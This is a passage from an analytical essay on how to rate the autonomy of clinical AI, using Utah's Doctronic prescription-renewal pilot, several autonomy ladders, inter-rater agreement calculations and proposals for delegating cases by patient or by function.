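The AI must refer cases that fall outside the guidelines, exceed a set complexity threshold, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a human review at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it back to a Doctronic physician. The agreement doesn't specify the complexity threshold or how soon the physician must respond.

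Physicians' review of the AI's own decisions decreases in three phases.

| Phase | What physicians review | Patients covered, under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 |
| 2 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | Next 1,000 |
| 3 | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, with a quarterly analysis of referred cases | Everyone after that |

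The state seems to have made these thresholds stricter. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had to complete at least 250 renewals in each of nine classes of medicine before leaving phase 1. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) likewise describes 250 requests per class in phase 1 and 1,000 in phase 2. Across the nine classes, that makes 2,250 and 9,000 cases. The agreement also lists performance measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them.

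The operating domain covers only one task but many drugs. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192, ranging from vitamin C to apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. The system has the same level of autonomy for both, although an unnecessary renewal of vitamin C would probably do no harm and a mistake with apixaban could be fatal.

### What the pilot has found

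The pilot's sponsors and critics disagree about how much clinical judgement a renewal requires. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as largely routine and often done without contacting the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) replied that each one requires a fresh clinical assessment. In a letter of 20 April, the board complained that it learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and recommended suspending it immediately.

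The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that the pilot was still in phase 1, so a physician approved every renewal. This was a good answer to the immediate safety worry, but it didn't address whether phases 2 and 3 would be safe.

In an early update on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state reported no serious safety incidents. Where physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

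In the data released in May, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the recommendations generally matched the judgement of Doctronic's physicians. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for the company whose product they were judging.

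As a rough calculation, suppose physicians disagree with one in ten of the AI's recommendations to renew. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and physicians would disagree with 72. In phase 1, they can stop all 72. In phase 2, they would find all 72, but only after the AI had issued the prescriptions. In phase 3, a random sample of 5–10% would include only about four to seven. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, and the AI may improve before phase 3 begins. If it doesn't, the state could learn from the monthly sample that the error rate was too high, but the sample would not protect most of the affected patients.

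More recent figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic summarises data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 72%, because many requests may have failed the identity or prescription checks before the AI could make a recommendation.

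In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. We can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many renewals they reviewed. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events, and the state is now checking Doctronic's results with help from 10 volunteer clinicians.

The pilot was probably still in phase 1 at the end of September. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two of the nine classes could have reached 250. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

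The most serious criticism is that the AI may not have access to patients' test results. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. The AI asks whether the patient has had the tests, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public documents to show that it can access the results. Without that access, they note, its rules cannot escalate a case based on those results.

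This is the same weakness as in the handover examples, where an AI may be confident because it lacks the fact that should lower its confidence. In May, the state considered requiring access to patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the information available to the AI with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because clinicians also work with incomplete information, but a family doctor who remembers the patient may know something that isn't on the pill bottle.

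### The pilot on three ladders

The placements below are based on the physician's role in each phase. They are an interpretation, since neither the state nor Doctronic seems to have used these ladders.

| Phase | Bitterman | Festor | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, physician approves first | 2 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 2, physician reviews every renewal afterwards | 3 | 3, arguably 2 | 4, arguably 3 |
| 3, physician reviews a sample | 3 | 3 | 4 |

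In phase 1, the AI makes a recommendation that a physician has to approve. That is clinical decision support on the Bitterman ladder and a suggestion on the Festor ladder. The Festor placement fits badly, as it did for guardrailed AMIE, because the physician depends on an interview that the AI conducted.

The AI could be level 2 or level 3 on the Kim ladder because the ladder doesn't define whose request counts. A patient's renewal request starts the AI, which looks like a preset trigger and so level 2. But it recommends a treatment without a clinician's request, which looks more like level 3.

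Phase 2 is hard to place on the Festor ladder. A physician checks every decision, as at level 2, but can't take over while the AI is making it, so level 3 seems the better fit. Still, a physician who reviews a renewal within the hour might be able to contact the pharmacy before the patient collects the tablets. How soon the review happens therefore matters more here than whether it happens, but the state's letter gives the timing only as "soon after".

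By phase 3, the system is at level 3 on both the Bitterman and Festor ladders. The AI decides routine cases alone and calls a physician for the rest. The same arrangement is at level 4 on the Kim ladder, where the clinician acts mainly as the fallback.

All of this assumes that the level changes when the physician's role changes. J3016 classifies a prototype by its design intent, even when a safety driver is on board, and the physicians in phase 1 are arguably Doctronic's safety drivers. Matt Pavelle, the company's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". If the same rule applies to Doctronic, the system has been at Bitterman level 3 since its first day, even though a physician approved every prescription.

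Patients and pharmacists will find it more useful to know how the system operates now, while its intended operation matters more to a regulator deciding whether to allow the pilot. A label such as "designed for level 3, now operating at level 2" would cover both, but none of the ladders has a label like this.

The agreement also protects a clinician who serves as the "named prescriber" while relying on the AI and having no direct contact with the patient. In phase 3, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a clinician who had never looked at it. Someone who graded the system from the paperwork would conclude that a clinician had approved the prescription.

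The AI can often stop safely when handling renewals, which is an advantage over most of the treatments discussed so far. If it can't decide, it can decline to renew, and a patient with two weeks of tablets left has time to see a doctor. This resembles the safe stop that J3016 requires at level 4. But a patient who took their last apixaban tablet this morning doesn't have that time, because missing doses raises the risk of a clot.

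Utah has since approved other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers projects by Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), one new pilot lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case. If they do so before the patient gets the medicine, the acne system is at a lower level than Doctronic's would be in phase 3, even though choosing a new treatment is harder than renewing an old one.

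### Does the pilot refute Topol's forecast?

In his 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, Topol predicted that medicine as a whole would not pass level 3, because he thought people would not accept a complete lack of human oversight. He allowed that AI might go further in certain individual tasks.

The Utah pilot is consistent with this forecast. Even in phase 3, physicians would remain on standby, which is level 3 on the driving scale that Topol used. The same arrangement is level 4 on the Kim ladder, so someone who used that number might wrongly conclude that the forecast had failed. Renewing listed medicines is also a single task, so it would fall under Topol's exception even if Doctronic removed the physicians altogether.

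The autonomous eye examination for diabetic retinopathy is a plausible exception, because it may already be at level 4 for one step, interpreting the image.

It's hard to say what would count against Topol's forecast. Many single tasks at level 4 might eventually amount to most of medicine, but he set no threshold. The forecast is also about what people will tolerate, so better software alone can't refute it. Evidence from Utah about what people will tolerate is mixed. The state government waived its rules to let an AI renew prescriptions, but 11 of the 14 members of its medical board signed a letter asking the state to stop.

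### Why a high score doesn't give a system a high level

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is much better at diagnosis than a system that renews prescriptions needs to be. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

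| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These scores measure capability, meaning how well the system does the task, and not autonomy, meaning what it may do without a human. Within the simulation, MAI-DxO chose the tests and made the final diagnosis with nobody checking, but no patient's care depended on it. If a hospital used it to suggest diagnoses to doctors, it would be at Bitterman level 2 and Festor level 1. If the hospital let it order treatment with a doctor on standby, it would be at level 3 on both, even though its accuracy would be the same.

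Doctronic's system could therefore be at a higher level than MAI-DxO while doing a much easier job. A cheap insulin pump that follows a simple formula could be at a higher level than both.

The case for letting a system act alone is still stronger if it clearly outperforms physicians, as the *JAMA* article on autonomous AI argues. But a system that scores 83% misdiagnoses 17 of every 100 hard cases, and the score doesn't show whether the system would recognise those cases and hand them over. At level 3, that ability matters almost as much as accuracy. Somebody also has to give the system permission to act, as Utah did for Doctronic, and take responsibility for the results.

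### Would two raters give a system the same level?

None of the four main ladders came with a test of whether independent raters would agree on a system's level, though someone may have run one since. Rokach used two models to decide which trials involved AI, but reports no measure of agreement between coders on the levels of autonomy.

Such a test would take fairly little work. Two people could independently grade the same 100 systems from the same documents. The share of identical grades would not be enough to show that the grading is reliable, because raters often agree by chance when most systems are at one level.

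Suppose each rater puts 80 systems at level 2 and 20 at level 3, and they agree on 74 of the 100. If they had assigned the same numbers of grades at random, they would have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

(0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.19 is poor. In this example, the raters agreed on only 7 of the 33 systems that at least one of them put at level 3. A hospital that relied on one of these raters to identify the systems that act without a clinician's approval could easily miss some.

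The Utah pilot suggests where raters would disagree. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* calls Doctronic's system an "autonomous AI agent", while the state, in its letter, reserves a weaker term, semi-autonomous, for phase 3. Two careful raters could read the same agreement and put the system at Bitterman level 2 or level 3, depending on whether they graded its current use or its design. More training wouldn't resolve that disagreement unless the instructions specified which to grade. A fair test would therefore need to specify the system's version, the date and the decision before anyone assigned a level.

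## Is one number per system enough?

Even if two raters agreed on the version, the date and the decision to grade, their number would leave out much of what a clinician needs to know, including which parts of the job the software does alone. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of medical robots, warns that "a single autonomy label" can hide differences in decision support, physical action, workflow and human oversight.

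A single number also doesn't show differences between patients. A program that reads bowel biopsies may be reliable for most adults but not for someone who has had a stem cell transplant, which can lead to a rare bowel disease that the program was not trained to recognise. Nor does the number show how much harm an error could cause. In Utah, the same level covered vitamin C and apixaban.

J3016 avoids part of this problem by assigning a level to each feature of a car and specifying the conditions in which that feature is designed to operate. The Bitterman, Festor and Kim scales assign a level to the whole system, so they omit this detail.

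### Rating each function separately

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* comes closest to the driving rule. Shujaat rates perception, planning, execution and workflow management separately. In Shujaat's example of a dental implant system, one module marks anatomical boundaries on a scan and the dentist confirms them, so that module is at level 2. The robot that then guides the implant along the approved path is at level 3.

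The two modules need different tests. Developers should check the accuracy of the image analysis, but for the robot they also need to test whether it stops reliably when the dentist interrupts it.

Shujaat provides a checklist for assigning the levels. These are its main questions:

| Question | Levels 0–1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it carry out a clinical action by itself? | No | No | Yes, once a clinician starts it | Yes, within a bounded workflow | Yes, from start to finish |
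| When must a clinician approve? | Always beforehand | Always beforehand | Before the delegated task | At checkpoints or for exceptions | Not in real time |
| What oversight does it need? | Direct, continuous control | Active review | Supervision, with power to override | Review at checkpoints | Review afterwards or by the institution |
| How restricted is its domain? | Little or not at all | Defined diagnostic or planning scope | Strictly bounded | Narrow and validated | Highly restricted |
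| Can people reverse a failure? | Easily | Usually | Partly | Less easily | Possibly not |

The rater also records on the checklist whether the system can change the clinical environment and who is accountable. If the answers point to different levels, the rater chooses the highest level of "delegated execution" (what the system may do without a human) that the system's domain permits.

That rule is necessary because the last row, reversibility, often conflicts with the others. Software that revises an aligner plan and sends it for manufacture is at level 4, yet a dentist can usually correct a bad aligner. Advice to extract a tooth is only level 2, but the extraction is permanent. Shujaat accepts that risk is partly independent of autonomy, so it is better to treat the reversibility row as a tendency than as a test.

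Rating by function also better describes guardrailed AMIE, which interviewed patients on its own but needed a physician's approval for any advice. Its recommendations would be at level 2, but its interviewing might be at level 4 if taking a history counts as a "clinical action", a term the checklist doesn't define.

The main drawback of separate ratings is that they may not show how one function affects another. Suppose the image module marks the nerve in the lower jaw two millimetres too low, and the dentist confirms the boundary without noticing the error. The robot could then follow the approved path perfectly and still drill into the nerve. Developers therefore have to test the functions together as well as separately.

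Separate ratings are also harder to communicate and to assign reliably. Six levels across four functions allow 1,296 combinations. If two raters agreed on each function 90% of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would agree on all four for only about 66% of systems. They would also have to agree on where one function ends and the next begins.

### Reporting four dimensions

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* would have developers report four things: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous human input; and who holds authority and remains accountable. One of its examples is a robot that performs thyroid ultrasound scans:

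- The robot scans the patient's neck by itself.
- The AI detects nodules and extracts the features that doctors use to judge their risk.
- The scan proceeds without a person steering the probe.
- Safety staff supervise, and clinicians interpret the findings.

The review calls the scanning "fully autonomous" but puts the system at "task-based autonomy", the third of its four levels. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the first is about the robot's movement and the second also covers the people around it. A reader who saw only one could easily get the wrong idea.

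The review still gives each system an overall label, and these labels are a poor guide to how dangerous the system is. Its examples of high autonomy are patient intake and long-term companion robots, while most surgical robots remain at its lower two levels. The same technical ability can carry very different risks depending on how invasive the task is, how vulnerable the patient is and whether a human can take over in time. None of the four dimensions directly measures the severity of harm, so a fifth that does would be useful.

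The scheme also suits robots better than software. For a program that only drafts prescriptions, the first dimension would be nearly empty, and the fourth would have to cover approval, override and accountability, which may belong to three different people.

### Dividing the work by patient

Another approach is to let the AI's role vary from one patient to the next. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that, depending on the case, the AI decides alone, the clinician decides alone, or the clinician decides after seeing the AI's prediction. Ibrahim Habli, who helped design the Festor ladder, also worked on this proposal.

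A team of clinicians and developers would write the rules for choosing a route, which Jia and colleagues call delegation criteria. The team first asks whether the task is suitable at all. Reading images usually is, whereas intensive care is less suitable because patients vary so much and treatment needs constant adjustment. The team then considers five further factors together:

- the patient's history, symptoms and other test results;
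- how much each possible output would affect the patient's care;
- how confident the AI is;
- the kinds of case the AI tends to get wrong;
- the kinds of case humans tend to get wrong.

Earlier methods relied mainly on the AI's confidence and on whether it predicted a normal result. One such method for breast screening, by Leibig and colleagues, had 2.6% higher sensitivity and 1.0% higher specificity than radiologists working unaided. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Improving both is notable because raising one usually lowers the other.

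Jia and colleagues apply their criteria to COBIx, an AI that reads biopsies from the large bowel. It first excludes blurred slides and the wrong kinds of tissue, then classifies the rest as normal or as one of four types of abnormality. The proposed rules would work like this for five adult patients:

| AI's result | Other information | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | Bowel looked normal during endoscopy | AI alone |
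| Confidently normal | Bowel looked abnormal during endoscopy | Pathologist |
| Confidently abnormal | Any endoscopy result | Pathologist, with the AI's prediction |
| Not confident | Any endoscopy result | Pathologist, who may ask for the prediction |
| Not used | Earlier transplant and suspected complication | Pathologist alone |

The endoscopy report is a valuable check because it doesn't rely on the slide. An AI can confidently misread a slide, but a doctor who saw inflammation in the bowel has independent evidence that something is wrong.

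A well-calibrated confidence score of 0.9 means that the AI is right nine times in ten, so if it gave that score to 250 biopsies it called normal, about 25 would be abnormal. The endoscopy check would catch some of these, but it could miss microscopic colitis, for example, in which the bowel usually looks normal. The confidence threshold for letting the AI decide alone would therefore have to be much higher than 0.9.

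Dividing by patient resembles level 3 on the Festor ladder, where the AI decides routine cases and calls a human for the rest. It improves on level 3 because the rules use facts the AI may not have, and because a human decides in advance which findings are too important to leave to the AI. A single level would also not show how often the AI acts alone. COBIx would probably be at Festor level 3 whether it decided 2% or 60% of cases alone, so a hospital should report that percentage alongside the level.

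The AI may save less time than the number of cases it handles suggests. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 biopsies, of which 350 are normal, and a pathologist spends two minutes on each normal one and eight on each of the others, for a total of 5,900 minutes. If the AI correctly reports 200 of the normal biopsies alone, it removes 20% of the cases but only 400 minutes, or about 7% of the work. Jia and colleagues make the same point without these figures. They also worry that trainees would see too few normal cases to learn what normal looks like, and might then diagnose disease too often.

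*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) raises the deeper objection that it takes clinical judgement to know a case is easy. Taking routine cases away from clinicians would also erode their expertise and remove the "easy wins" that keep them motivated.

The first objection is weaker for COBIx than for many systems, because an endoscopist has already examined the patient and the rules use that judgement. The objection is much stronger for a chatbot that decides by itself which callers have a minor complaint. Clinicians could plausibly lose expertise, but the two colonoscopy studies gave mixed evidence on this, and neither tested this arrangement.

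COBIx's three routes are a proposal, and Jia and colleagues report no trial of them. Simon Graham and David Snead, who worked on the example, co-founded the pathology AI company Histofy and hold shares in it.

### Using fewer levels

If six levels can't capture all these differences, one response is to use a shorter scale for a narrower purpose. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, the October 2025 survey, uses four levels to determine which tests a medical language model needs.

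| Level | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0, inform | Explain what an MRI scan is | Accuracy, completeness, readability |
| 1, transform and combine information | List the medicines in a discharge note | Missing facts, and whether claims match their sources |
| 2, support decisions | Judge whether an MRI scan is appropriate for a patient | Consistent reasoning, well-calibrated confidence, unsafe advice |
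| 3, act under supervision | Gather earlier results, draft an order and queue it for sign-off | Task success, correct use of other software, a traceable record |

Higher levels keep the problems of lower levels and add new ones. A level 3 agent that drafts an order can still invent a fact, a problem already present at level 0, and can also send the order to the wrong part of the record system. The scale is therefore useful to testers, who can start with the tests for the lowest level and add more as the level rises.

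The scale ends at level 3, where a clinician approves every action, so it would have no place for Doctronic's system once that system started issuing renewals without prior approval. The survey expects future systems to carry out some low-risk steps without approval for each one, which would require either another level or a broader level 3.

The level also doesn't show how many cases a model handles. The survey favours a model that is 99% accurate on 20% of a task over one that is 80% accurate on 80% of it, though both could be at the same level. Out of 1,000 cases, the first makes 2 errors and sends 800 cases to clinicians, while the second makes 160 errors and sends 200. The first model makes 158 fewer errors but gives clinicians 600 more cases, some of which they will get wrong.

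*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, the July 2026 review of medical agents, concludes that no current system fully reaches the top of its three levels, which requires an agent to run a whole clinical workflow. This definition combines independence with breadth, so an eye-screening program that interprets images without a clinician is too independent for the middle, cooperative level but too narrow for the fully autonomous one.

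Guni and colleagues at Imperial College London use names instead of numbers for levels of autonomy in an August 2026 article in *Frontiers in Science*. According to HospiMedica's *AI Framework Aims to Turn Medical Care from Reactive to Preventive* (2026), an "advisory" tool supports a clinician's judgement, a "copilot" shares tasks under the clinician's control, and a "navigator" works with minimal oversight. Most current applications are advisory tools or copilots. Guni and colleagues think navigators could emerge in areas such as remote monitoring, personalised treatment and robotic surgery.

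Names such as "navigator" avoid confusion with the numbered driving levels, but they have their own associations. In a car, a navigator suggests the route and the driver decides, and Festor and colleagues used satellite navigation to illustrate their lowest level of AI assistance. "Copilot" is also ambiguous, since it is the middle role for Guni and colleagues, while the October 2025 survey places clinical copilots at its highest level.

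### Letting authority grow with evidence

A fixed level also suggests that a system's role is settled when it goes on sale. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue that a system should earn its autonomy in stages. They compare clinical AI to a measuring instrument, which nobody should use on patients until it has been calibrated and confirmed fit for purpose.

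In their design, a core of fixed clinical rules produces the basic output, and an AI assistant checks it against the patient's history and recent events. The assistant's authority grows in three stages:

1. It monitors the output and flags anything that looks wrong, but takes no direct action.
2. Once people have confirmed that it is reliable, it may recommend alternatives and set priorities, and humans can still review the results.
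3. After convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour, it may act directly in a few clearly defined uses, under continued supervision.

The stage therefore describes what the system is allowed to do at a given site, based on the evidence so far. The same software could correctly be at different stages in two hospitals. Utah's three phases of physician review work in a similar way.

Zabolotnii and colleagues also propose focusing checks on the errors that could do the most harm. Inexpensive models would sort the cases, stronger models would examine the doubtful ones, and humans would review any that were still unresolved or high-risk. This accounts for differences in harm better than an autonomy level alone can, but it relies on the first model to identify the risky cases.

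Software changes while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a hospital wants 3,000 reviewed recommendations without a serious error before it lets the system act directly, enough to rule out an error rate above about one in 1,000. At 20 recommendations a day, that takes 150 days. If the developer replaces the model every 90 days and the count restarts each time, the system will never reach the third stage. If the count carries over, the hospital may be trusting a new model because of the old one's record.

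A reasonable compromise would be to run the new model on stored cases and carry over the old model's evidence only where the two models' answers match. The hospital would also need a rule for moving a system back a stage when its performance falls.

### The case for a short vocabulary

The best defence of the ladders is that people can remember them. A nurse starting a shift needs to know whether a machine will act without approval, and may have no time to read four ratings and a set of delegation criteria. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) similarly defends a traffic-light scheme by saying that clinicians need "a simple mental model for matching oversight to risk". Its green zone includes chart summaries that a clinician will review, its yellow zone diagnostic suggestions, and its red zone autonomous prescribing without formal evidence and governance.

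The case for a simple vocabulary is even stronger for patients. Shujaat argues that informed consent should cover the AI's level of autonomy as well as its use, and that the distinction between advice and action matters most. A patient can understand "the software suggests and your dentist decides" without knowing anything about image segmentation.

This is a good defence of a common scale, but medicine doesn't have one yet. As long as "level 2" means different things in different schemes, the number is memorable but easily misunderstood. Each new scheme with its own levels, however sensible, makes that problem slightly worse.

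A short label could still include more than a number. For COBIx, it might read, "Festor level 3: reports normal biopsies on its own when the endoscopy was also normal; a pathologist decides all others." This identifies the scale, the function and the patients, and a clinician could read it in a few seconds. A patient would need only the part after the colon.
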